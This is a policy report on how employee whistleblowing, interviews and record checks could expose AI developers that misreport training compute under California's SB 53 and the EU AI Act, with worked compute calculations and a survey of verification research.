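# Employee whistleblowing as a way to detect misreported AI training compute

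## Training compute reports and how they can be false

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication; FLOP/s is the rate per second. Lawmakers in California and the European Union use training compute to decide which models carry extra safety duties, because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The number comes largely from the developer. An authority has few independent ways to check whether the declared figure (the training compute that a developer states to an authority or to the public) omits some training.

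People who work on or around a training run may know if its compute was misreported. These insiders include the developer's employees and contractors, and staff at the cloud and data-centre companies that supply the chips. A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, and a tip is the information they pass on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists whistleblower protection among the ways to check the figures that developers declare and to find undeclared runs. What a tip would have to contain depends on how developers arrive at the figure and what the law requires them to do with it.

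### Two ways to calculate the figure

During training, a model processes a long stream of text fragments, or tokens, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Hence the usual approximation:

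training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, applies this formula to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens and gets 6 × 1.7 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^13, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. The formula also ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

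The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP.

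The two methods draw on different records. The first needs the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which developers guard closely. The second needs chip counts, running times and utilisation, some of which a cloud supplier may also hold. The two results differ even when everyone is honest. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues report an average difference of about 1.4 times, and they cite earlier work in which the gap reached a factor of two. A 50% gap between the two figures is therefore weak evidence that a developer has misreported.

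### What California and the EU ask for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that has trained a model with more than that, or has begun training one and intends to use that much, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data; in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly and the training process rewards the better attempts. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages, though the operations used to train two separate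 models are not added together.

SB 53 does not require anyone to file a compute figure. The transparency report that a developer must publish with a new frontier model covers matters such as its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers calculate their compute privately and use the result to decide whether they must report. A developer that wrongly puts its only large model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the statute's threshold, therefore publishes no report, and there may be no false document in California. The statute does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith, but it is doubtful that a bare compute figure counts as one. The California Legislature seems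 to have seen part of this problem, since it instructed the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Article 52 gives the provider, the company that places the model on the market, two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model is in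 development or use. The notification must include the information that shows why the presumption applies; the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #27* gives the estimated amount of compute as an example.

Article 53 also requires providers to keep technical documentation, with exemptions for certain open-source models. This duty applies from a much lower threshold, since the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include the computational resources used in training (for example the number of FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office has been able to enforce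 these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, but that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Neither duty requires an exact number. Providers may use either method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported value, and the European Commission expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. The EU threshold may also change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. If the EU adopted the higher value, a wrong figure near 10^26 would decide a model's status in both the EU and the US.

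### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model in two phases on the same 20,000 chips. The first phase uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the second uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer declares only the first phase's compute to the European Commission and repeats that number in public.

Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation. For the omitted phase, the arithmetic is as follows.

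| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective speed of the cluster | 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 | 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Duration | (6 × 10^25) ÷ (8 × 10^18) | 7.5 million seconds, about 87 days |
| Chip time | 20,000 × 7.5 million ÷ 3,600 | about 42 million chip-hours |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | 41.7 million × $2 | about $83 million |
| Power at 1.3 kW per chip | 20,000 × 1.3 kW | 26 MW |

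The set-up is realistic for a large recent training run. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and the H100's peak is close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that is standard for training. The $2 price and the 1.3 kW are assumptions, and the power figure is meant to include each chip's share of servers, networking and cooling. The formula based on the model gives the same total if the model has, say, 500 billion active parameters and processes 20 trillion tokens in the second phase: 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25.

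On 100,000 chips, the number xAI's Memphis cluster reached in July 2024, the omitted phase would last only about 17 days and its power draw would rise to 130 MW, but the chip-hours and cost would stay the same. The cost does depend on utilisation, and would be about $167 million at 20% and about $56 million at 60%.

In the EU, the model would still be presumed to have systemic risk and the developer would still have to notify, because 8 × 10^25 is already well above 10^25. But the omission makes the technical documentation false in more than one place, because the developer would also have to leave about 54 gigawatt-hours (26 MW over 87 days) out of its energy figure. In California, the omission determines whether the model counts as a frontier model. A developer with no other model above 10^26 would avoid the statute entirely, while one that is already a frontier developer would avoid only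 the duties that apply to this model.

### Omission, undercounting and disagreement

The hypothetical developer omitted a training run from its report. It could also have declared nothing, leaving authorities unaware that the model existed. Erben and colleagues treat that as a separate problem from under-reporting the compute of a known model, and they discuss different remedies for it. An official can question a reported figure, but must first discover an undeclared model. The two problems are more alike for an insider, because in both cases the missing fact is that certain training took place, which a person can report without calculating anything.

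A developer that declares every run can still report a false total by putting a wrong value into the formula. If the invented developer declared both phases but entered a utilisation of 23% instead of 40%, its total would fall from 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to about 8 × 10^25, and 23% is within the normal range. The token count can also be wrong. One model in the European Commission's guidelines made 164 passes over a data set of 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. Counting the data set only once would understate the compute by a factor of 164. To expose an undercount, an insider needs to know the true value of the input, or at least that the declared one is wrong.

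In other cases, the parties agree on what happened but disagree about what compute counts. The clearest example is synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this data unless the data are publicly accessible. It includes discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data, arguing that it resembles the making of any other data set and that its compute is hard to attribute, though they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act names synthetic data among the activities to include. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

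The European Commission and Erben and colleagues also differ on how to count compute for models that a developer assembles from existing ones. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single mixture of experts. The Commission's rule is to include the training compute of the weights that go into the new model, which points to a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, but concede that developers might exploit this to hide compute. Both would exclude failed experiments and tests that do not improve the model.

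These disputes can involve as much compute as a deliberate omission. If the invented developer had spent its 6 × 10^25 FLOP on generating private training data, the Commission would expect the total to include it, the study's recommended rule would exclude it, and the Californian text could be read either way. An employee who saw the cluster busy for 87 days and then read a declared figure that left this work out might report a concealed run in good faith, and be right under EU law but perhaps wrong under Californian law. Written assumptions help distinguish a disagreement about counting from a false report, because a developer that tells the AI Office which activities it excluded, and why, is disagreeing openly rather than misdescribing the activity.

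With a 30% margin, a declared 8 × 10^25 allows a true value of up to 1.04 × 10^26, so an estimate can satisfy the Commission and fall below California's threshold even though the true value is above it. The omitted phase in the example equals 75% of the declared figure, which is far outside this margin but smaller than the twofold gap that can separate honest estimates made by different methods. Erben and colleagues propose comparing the two methods as a check, but they would call a gap implausible only if it were more than tenfold, and they accept that the comparison cannot detect fraud because the developer supplies the inputs. If a developer leaves the second phase out of both calculations, the two figures will still agree.

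### Tips, leaks and interviews

An authority could learn of the missing phase in several ways, only some of which are whistleblowing. An engineer at the invented company who writes to the AI Office that the declared figure leaves out a second phase has given a tip. She doesn't need to prove it, since the dates and the name of the cluster may be enough for the AI Office to request the relevant records. Reporting the omission to a manager who has the authority to correct the figure is also whistleblowing, although the AI Office may never hear of it.

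An employee who goes to a newspaper instead of an official is leaking. She still acts on her own initiative, but a journalist cannot compel the company to produce its training logs, and may have to protect her by withholding the details that would let an official find them. An official who reads the article can open an inquiry, but starts with less information than she could have given directly.

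In an interview, the inspector takes the initiative and the employee answers questions. California's general whistleblower law reflects this difference. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, as quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists disclosures to a government agency or a superior separately from giving information to a public body that is conducting an investigation. The quoted passage does not mention the press, which matters for an employee's protection against retaliation. A tip or a leak can reveal a training run that no official suspected. An interview can draw out information that an employee would never have volunteered, but the inspector needs a reason to ask, and someone must already know which cluster and which months to ask about.

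## Three views of how far insiders can be relied on

Researchers who study how to verify compliance with AI rules disagree about how far inspectors can rely on insiders for leads. Most of their work concerns treaties rather than laws such as SB 53 or the AI Act. They typically study how the United States and China could each check that the other keeps to an agreed limit, when the government being inspected may be helping its companies cheat. A government can watch its citizens and block their messages in ways a company cannot, so conclusions about treaties probably understate what insiders could reveal about a company acting alone.

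Three views recur. The first is that insiders are the means of detection an authority could use soonest. The second is that a determined developer can limit knowledge of a concealed run to a small, loyal group. The third is that a tip mainly helps an authority decide where to look, and that the authority must then prove the case with records and measurements. Some authors hold parts of all three.

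### The detector closest to hand

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what insiders could contribute. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, based on 18 expert interviews and not yet formally peer reviewed. It deals with activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, such as the invented developer's omitted phase, which used 20,000 chips for 87 days. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which, if fully built, could be enough to verify compliance without the others.

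| Layer | How it could expose a false declaration | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
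| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total compute, which the declared uses must add up to | Unsolved technical problems; someone must make and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a formal channel | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews of personnel | Staff give inconsistent answers or reveal a violation by accident | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
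| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The case for insiders rests largely on the last column. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could circumvent the three technical layers until research and construction are much further along. Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, and governments already run them in other fields. Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they rate the feasibility of whistleblower programmes as "High", with less than a year of preparation. The vast majority of the approaches they survey would need years of research first. They also expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, but the feasibility rating covers how readily a state could set one up and doesn't measure how many violations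 it would detect.

Insiders can also report many kinds of violation, including a false declaration, an undeclared run on a known cluster or an entire hidden data centre, whereas a sensor measures only one quantity. Scher and Thiergart point out that people can provide evidence about even loosely worded commitments, while technical methods tend to verify narrow claims. This matters for training compute because many disputes are about what the chips were used for. An inspector cannot tell from a power meter whether 87 days of activity went into training a model or generating synthetic data for it.

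Methods of finding data centres from outside are of little use here. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites can reliably find facilities with computing power equivalent to about 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, if nobody has tried to hide them. The invented developer's cluster is above that size, but its location was never a secret. The developer hid what the cluster did for three months, which satellite photographs don't show.

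A further argument is that insiders make the other layers harder to defeat. A violator who wants to fool a chip's security features needs people to find or design a weakness, tamper with the hardware or slip an altered design into production, and any of them could talk. An expert who had worked in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know of a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Forging financial documents is also riskier when the staff who prepare them have a safe way to report it.

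*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks whistleblowers first among eight mechanisms against covert projects, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and search warrants. The ranking reflects an informal weighing of costs and benefits. The paper covers research that a treaty would forbid, which is easier to hide than a large training run because many experiments need only a few chips.

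Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates whistleblower programmes "High" against non-state violators and "Low" against states. Of the six countermeasures he compares, only whistleblower programmes place a "Very low" burden on everyone else. His paper is about training spread over many sites. Someone has to buy, install and maintain the equipment at each site, so more sites mean more potential witnesses. Other rules that push a violator towards more sites therefore also make whistleblowing more effective. He proposes a reward programme for reports of unauthorised training runs, modelled on one that a bill passed by the US Senate would create for violations of chip export controls.

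The "High" rating should not be applied to every concealed run, because it depends on a large workforce at many locations, and the hypothetical developer used one cluster. The "Low" rating is based on the difficulty of using one state's programme to reach people inside another state's projects. SB 53 and the AI Act regulate companies, so the "High" rating is more relevant to them, but an engineer in California who wants to report to the AI Office in Brussels still faces a milder form of the same problem.

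Insiders may also fear what a secret project will produce, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that whistleblowing may work against such projects for this reason. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, in order to delay AI systems far more capable than people at every cognitive task. If insiders already have this motive, the treaty's task is to reduce the risks they face by speaking up.

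Article X of the draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith give credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including a falsified declaration. It would also protect relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Governments would have to prevent retaliation, including blacklisting, visa cancellation and imprisonment, and contract terms restricting such disclosures would be void. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and governments would offer them and their families asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues included these provisions because the international nuclear safeguards, on which they modelled parts of the treaty, do not protect informants from their own governments.

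Fear of what an AI might do is a weaker motive for reporting when the offence is a misstated compute figure. A researcher on a secret project to build superintelligence may believe that lives depend on her report. An engineer who learns that her employer left a training phase out of its declared figure may think the model harmless and the omission a matter for lawyers. She would need another reason to risk her job, such as dislike of the deception or the prospect of a reward. Scher and colleagues are wary of rewards, since a government might regard them as paying its citizens to defect. That objection is much weaker when the authority and the employee are in the same country.

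Rahman, Scher, Thiergart and the drafters of the treaty all wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and build on one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers would suggest. They argue from precedents in other fields, and their ratings are judgements about what would work rather than counts of violations that insiders exposed or missed.

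### A small and loyal circle

Baker and colleagues recommend relying on insiders but raise the most serious doubts about them. They call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A violator could involve only a few people, vet them thoroughly and keep them under surveillance. It could also use compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that each person knows only the part they need. These measures would not look suspicious, since AI developers have ordinary security reasons to restrict access to their most valuable projects. The paper discusses training, workplace culture, rewards and asylum as ways to encourage reports, but leaves open whether they would overcome a serious effort to keep staff loyal and ignorant.

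Other authors also concede that some projects could involve few people. Rahman accepts that a small team inside one secure facility could in principle carry out a centralised run. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but admit that a project on an alternative approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. AI systems that take over engineering work could further reduce the number of people involved.

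None of these authors goes on to conclude that insiders are not worth relying on. All six works either recommend whistleblower programmes or list them among the useful measures, and the case for the small and loyal circle has to be pieced together from their reservations. It is a strong case all the same, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that n people know of a concealed run and that each has an independent probability p of reporting it. The probability of at least one tip is then

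1 − (1 − p)^n

If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting, the probability that at least one reports is about 87%. If the developer tells only ten people, it falls to about 10%. If the developer keeps all 200 but chooses them so carefully that each person's chance drops to 0.1%, it is about 18%, and if it does both, about 1%. These inputs are invented, and people's decisions to speak are not really independent. A group of friends may all stay silent, or one person's report may embolden the rest. But the two sides can agree on the mechanism and still expect opposite results, because those who trust insiders have in mind a large number of people who know, while those who doubt them expect the violator to control both that number and each person's chance of reporting.

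The concession about a few researchers with ordinary hardware does not apply to a run large enough to matter under SB 53 or the AI Act. In the invented example, the omitted phase kept a large cluster busy for three months, so many people would know about the work. Far fewer would know that the developer had left it out of its declared figure, and a person needs both facts to recognise a violation. In California, where developers file no figure, perhaps only the managers and lawyers who decided that the model fell below the threshold would know about the omission.

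This also weakens the claim that the six layers are independent. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much of human intelligence draw on the same people. If those people do not know about the omission, these methods fail together and only the technical layers remain.

### Tips as leads, records as proof

The authority has the developer's declaration, which most employees do not. If an engineer tells the AI Office that a certain cluster was training a certain model from March to May, the office can check this against the declaration, even if she has no idea what her employer declared. On this view, a tip is valuable mainly as a lead, and it does not have to come from someone who understands the whole scheme.

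Under the treaty designed by Scher and colleagues, credible information about a suspected site, from a whistleblower or any other source, can lead to a challenge inspection at short notice. Once the treaty's Executive Council calls for one, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The council must approve each one by consensus, which is a weakness. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, however credible the tip.

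Scher expects the proof to come from search warrants. Research is difficult enough that people write down their ideas and experiments, so the notes, files and computers found in a search can show what a team was doing. A training run should leave similar evidence, because it needs schedules, budgets and records of failed hardware. Rahman likewise warns against relying on whistleblowers alone, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe whistleblower programmes as a complement to other ways of finding deliberately hidden data centres.

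For training compute, Scher and Thiergart describe a form of proof called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. A verifier tests the register, for instance by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

Over a year, the hypothetical developer's 20,000 chips provide about 175 million chip-hours, and the omitted phase used about 42 million of them, or 24%. A gap that large would be hard to overlook, so the developer would have to fill it with a false entry, perhaps by recording the 87 days as time spent answering customers' requests. Power readings might not expose the lie, because Baker and colleagues consider such high-level measurements too coarse to fully establish what kind of work the chips were doing. Rerunning the supposed work could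 expose it, but rerunning a whole year's entries would take a lot of computing. The verifier would know which entries to test if a tip named the months.

Between rival states, this kind of check needs a computing facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. A regulator has an easier task with a company in its own territory, because it may be able to demand the original logs.

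The strongest reason for insisting on confirmation is that insiders can be wrong or dishonest. An employee may have a grudge, or may not know that the developer has a defensible reason for excluding the work. Rewards add a financial motive to invent a violation. But records also depend on the people who keep them. If a developer can persuade its staff to falsify the register, the records will be consistent and the tip will appear mistaken. Documents prove a tip only if the people who wrote them were honest or careless, or if the verifier can compare them with something the developer does not control, such as a utility's electricity bills.

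### Private checks and routine visits

Baker and colleagues designed a whistleblower programme that tries to address these difficulties together. It is more a standing arrangement between a developer and a verifier than a hotline, and it puts potential whistleblowers in contact with the verifier before any of them has decided to speak. Its parts follow, roughly in the order an employee would encounter them.

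1. **Agreeing the limits.** The developer and the verifier settle in advance what staff may disclose. An employee may describe a possible violation in general terms and say where to investigate, but may not hand over digital copies of models, data or code unless a secure system keeps them confidential. The two sides can also agree on what the verifier may ask.

2. **Making the visit.** The developer regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the verifier has secured, perhaps an office near its own. Encrypted messages and anonymous browsing are not enough, because they do not protect someone who is on camera or whose computer the employer or the state has compromised. Routine visits mean that attendance reveals nothing about who has spoken, and if all visits last equally long, their length reveals nothing either.

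3. **Checking the declarations.** The developer loads information such as training code, or the allocation of compute among projects, onto a personal computer. An employee reads the parts that concern her own work. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen, so the verifier does not learn the developer's secrets and the developer cannot watch how she reacts. The verifier also takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to confirm that staff are seeing the same declarations that the developer made elsewhere.

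4. **Reporting and confirming.** The employee tells the verifier in private whether anything is false. The verifier then investigates, and pays a reward only if it can confirm the allegation independently.

The third step does the most to increase the number of employees who could notice a false report. In the invented example, an engineer who worked on the omitted phase would see that the list of projects assigns the cluster to other work during the time she was training a model on it. An engineer who worked only on the declared phase would find an accurate entry and have nothing to report, so the method still depends on someone who knows about the omitted phase checking the list.

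The developer could try to keep that person away, since it supplies the list of relevant staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier compare the list with publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their supposed job requires, and check whether the number of names is normal for the role. An impostor sent by the developer could also report the deception. Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest suppliers, since the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud company AWS each have around 100,000 employees. The programme would have to focus on the most relevant people there and might miss others.

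The paper raises further objections to its own design. Regular contact with outsiders could leak trade secrets, so the design limits what staff may say. A verifier might abuse the visits to press employees for more information, so the agreed list of questions lets the developer learn from its own staff whether this is happening. Paying only for confirmed allegations discourages false ones, but it also leaves a truthful employee unpaid if the developer has hidden the evidence well, a drawback the paper does not discuss. If every accomplice is loyal and the work is sufficiently compartmentalised, the staff may all read a false declaration and say it is true.

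Above all, the programme needs the developer's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could run a whistleblower programme without it, but would lose the routine visits. States might accept such visits as part of a treaty. The compute duties in SB 53 and the AI Act don't include them, and only the AI Act's duties would give an employee a recorded compute figure to check in the third step.

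Scher lists periodic statements in which at least five employees from different divisions attest that no prohibited work is under way. This simpler measure could put similar pressure on a developer. A comparable statement about training compute would force several people either to ask what the declared figure covers or to sign without knowing. It would not sway a loyal accomplice, but the developer would find it harder to keep the rest of its senior staff uninformed.

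### What the disagreement turns on

The reliability of insiders depends heavily on who can recognise a concealed run. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would know about each type of violation, including researchers, senior officials and procurement staff. The list is longest for a hidden data centre, which someone has to build and equip, and shorter for an undeclared run on a known cluster, the case closest to misreported compute. If cluster operators and finance staff can tell from their ordinary work that a large run took place, compartmentalisation protects the developer much less than the sceptics suppose.

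People who can see a training run may still say nothing. Scher and colleagues expect fear of the technology to lead insiders to speak up, while Baker and colleagues worry that vetting and loyalty will keep them quiet. Both views rest on little more than plausible motives. The behavior of AI company employees who have objected to their employer's conduct is better evidence, though most of them objected to something other than a compute figure.

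Other industries offer some evidence on whether tips can be more than leads. Several of these authors cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme as a model, but the money recovered after a tip does not show how many frauds went unreported or how much investigators already knew. Emissions fraud may be a closer parallel to false compute figures, because in both cases a company reports a physical quantity that outsiders can measure with some effort.

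The law affects how many people are willing to risk reporting. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would protect suppliers, contractors and relatives as well as employees, and would override confidentiality agreements. If current laws protect a narrower group, or protect reports of danger but not reports of false compute figures, some of the people best placed to notice a concealed training run would have to report it without legal protection.

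## What engineers, cluster operators and finance staff could see

Many people would notice a large training run, but few would see what the company declared about it. How much insiders could reveal therefore depends on whether anyone outside the leadership knows both what the chips did and what the company declared. Much of the answer can be inferred from the records that each group handles in its ordinary work.

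### Who would know about which violation

Baker and colleagues identify which staff could know about each of three types of violation. If a developer makes a false statement about a declared activity, the researchers and engineers who worked on it could notice. If the developer leaves out an entire use of a known cluster, the people who did the undeclared work and the staff who manage the cluster would know. If the cluster itself is secret, the potential witnesses also include construction, maintenance and security workers, suppliers of chips and energy, and finance, procurement and legal staff. The officials who ordered or coordinated the violation would know in every case, as would anyone whose job was to defeat technical checks.

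The invented developer made a false statement about a model and did not report one use of a known cluster. Baker and colleagues do not list finance and procurement staff for either violation, presumably because a company that already has a cluster can run it for another three months without buying anything unusual.

Baker and colleagues point out that an employee who suspects nothing may still know a fact that contradicts the declaration. There can be many such people. They counted the names that developers list in their papers and found 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Developers define a contributor differently, and the lists probably leave out most data-centre and supplier staff. The GPT-4 count excludes Microsoft, whose cloud division supported the training.

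| Role | Records they handle | What these can establish | What these leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | Training configurations, token counts, saved copies of the model | Which model it was, its size, and how much data it processed | What the company declared |
| Infrastructure engineers | Fault reports, restart logs, readings from chips, network and storage | When the run took place and how steadily it went | Often the model's identity and purpose |
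| Cluster operators | Job-scheduler logs, chip allocations, utilisation dashboards | Chip-hours for each job | What the job computed, and whether it counts |
| Finance and procurement staff | Invoices, budgets, purchase orders | Spending on chips or chip time | What the chips did |
| Compliance staff | Draft declarations, assumptions, inputs from other teams | The declared figure and what it covers | Whether the inputs are complete |
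| Cloud, data-centre and power suppliers | Bills, network traffic, power readings | Chips supplied, hours of use, electricity consumed | The code, the data and the model |

### Researchers and infrastructure engineers

Training researchers know the most about what a run was for. They write the configuration, which specifies the model's size and the amount of data. They also work with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals so that training can resume after a failure. In the invented example, the checkpoints would show that the second phase started from the model the first phase produced, so both phases count toward the same model's cumulative compute. Chip-hours and invoices could not establish that link.

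The systems that infrastructure engineers use to keep a training run going record a great deal about it. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 504 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2025. Monitoring software took about 750 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds, including the chips' temperature, power and activity and the traffic to storage. Lablup detected 523 checkpoints in 55 days from bursts of writing to storage. The training run saved a checkpoint about every 2 hours 13 minutes during the main phase, every 3 hours 19 minutes after the developer moved to longer texts, and every 80 minutes in a final phase with even longer texts. An engineer who looked after only the storage could have noticed from these intervals that the training had changed phase, without seeing the model.

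Equipment failures make more people aware of a large run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips, which Rahman converts to about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the omitted phase's 42 million chip-hours would produce more than 800 interruptions, or nine or ten a day for 87 days. Each time, on-call engineers might have to find the faulty server, take it out of service and restart the job. They would know that a very large training job was running, though perhaps only by a code name.

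There may be no single group that sees the whole training run. Five companies operated the Solar Open cluster. Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Lablup provided the scheduling software, Nvidia supplied the chips and VAST Data supplied the storage. When the job took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes, the application's logs showed only a delay, and the storage readings alone did not reveal the cause. The companies found the cause by putting all their records on one timeline. An investigator reconstructing a concealed run would face a similar task, but some of the people holding the records might not want to help.

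### Cluster operators

Cluster operators manage which jobs get which chips. Their main record is the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns the chips. The log shows how many chips each job was assigned and when it started and ended, so operators can calculate the job's chip-hours.

Large training runs stand out in such logs. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) studied a Japanese cluster of 800 Nvidia H100 chips while a single project used it to develop medical language models. Jobs on 17 or more eight-chip servers made up 3.3% of jobs but used 73.3% of the chip time. The operators could also follow the project's progress. Large jobs appeared steadily from mid-January to early March 2025, and medium-sized ones became more common from mid-February, probably because the team was moving on to fine-tuning. An operator of the invented developer's cluster could hardly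 miss 87 days of work on 20,000 chips.

The log shows less about what a job computed. On the shared cluster described in *OmniPilot* (2026), the scheduler's database recorded how heavily each job used its chips and how it ended, but not the model, the number format or how fast the job processed tokens. The researchers could link only 903 of 500,000 jobs to software like vLLM, a common program for running language models. An operator inside an AI company may see much more. According to *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025), the complete source code and logs of every job are available on production clusters at Microsoft and SenseTime, among others.

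An operator who calculates a model's compute from scheduler records could miss most of the real training by leaving out cancelled jobs on the assumption that they produced nothing useful. On the SAKURAONE cluster, cancelled jobs used 73.5% of the chip time, while jobs marked as failed used only 0.3%. Many of the cancelled jobs were probably useful runs, because researchers commonly set a generous maximum length and stop a run once the model has stopped improving.

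A cluster operator could also overestimate compute by misreading utilisation. Dashboards usually show the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, but the compute formula needs the share of its peak speed that it achieves. On the same cluster, jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median dashboard utilisation of 98.4%, but when Konishi and colleagues ran a standard training benchmark on 32 servers, it reached only 38.3% of peak speed. If the invented company's operator put 98% into the formula, she would get about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the omitted phase instead of 6 × 10^25. She would be right that the phase had been omitted, but might wrongly report that it alone had crossed California's threshold.

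### Finance and procurement staff

Finance staff would see a cost of about $83 million for the omitted phase only if the developer rented its chips or charged its own projects for chip time. The invoices or internal charges would then show the number of chips and the dates. If the developer owns the cluster and does not divide its cost among projects, the accounts would show only the combined cost of chips, electricity and salaries for all the cluster's work that year.

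Procurement staff see hardware purchases. Rahman expects AI hardware purchases worth millions or billions of dollars by private companies in a market economy to be easy to detect, and suggests auditing organisations suspected of hiding such purchases. Purchase records are strong evidence that a cluster exists, but they cannot show what the company later used it for.

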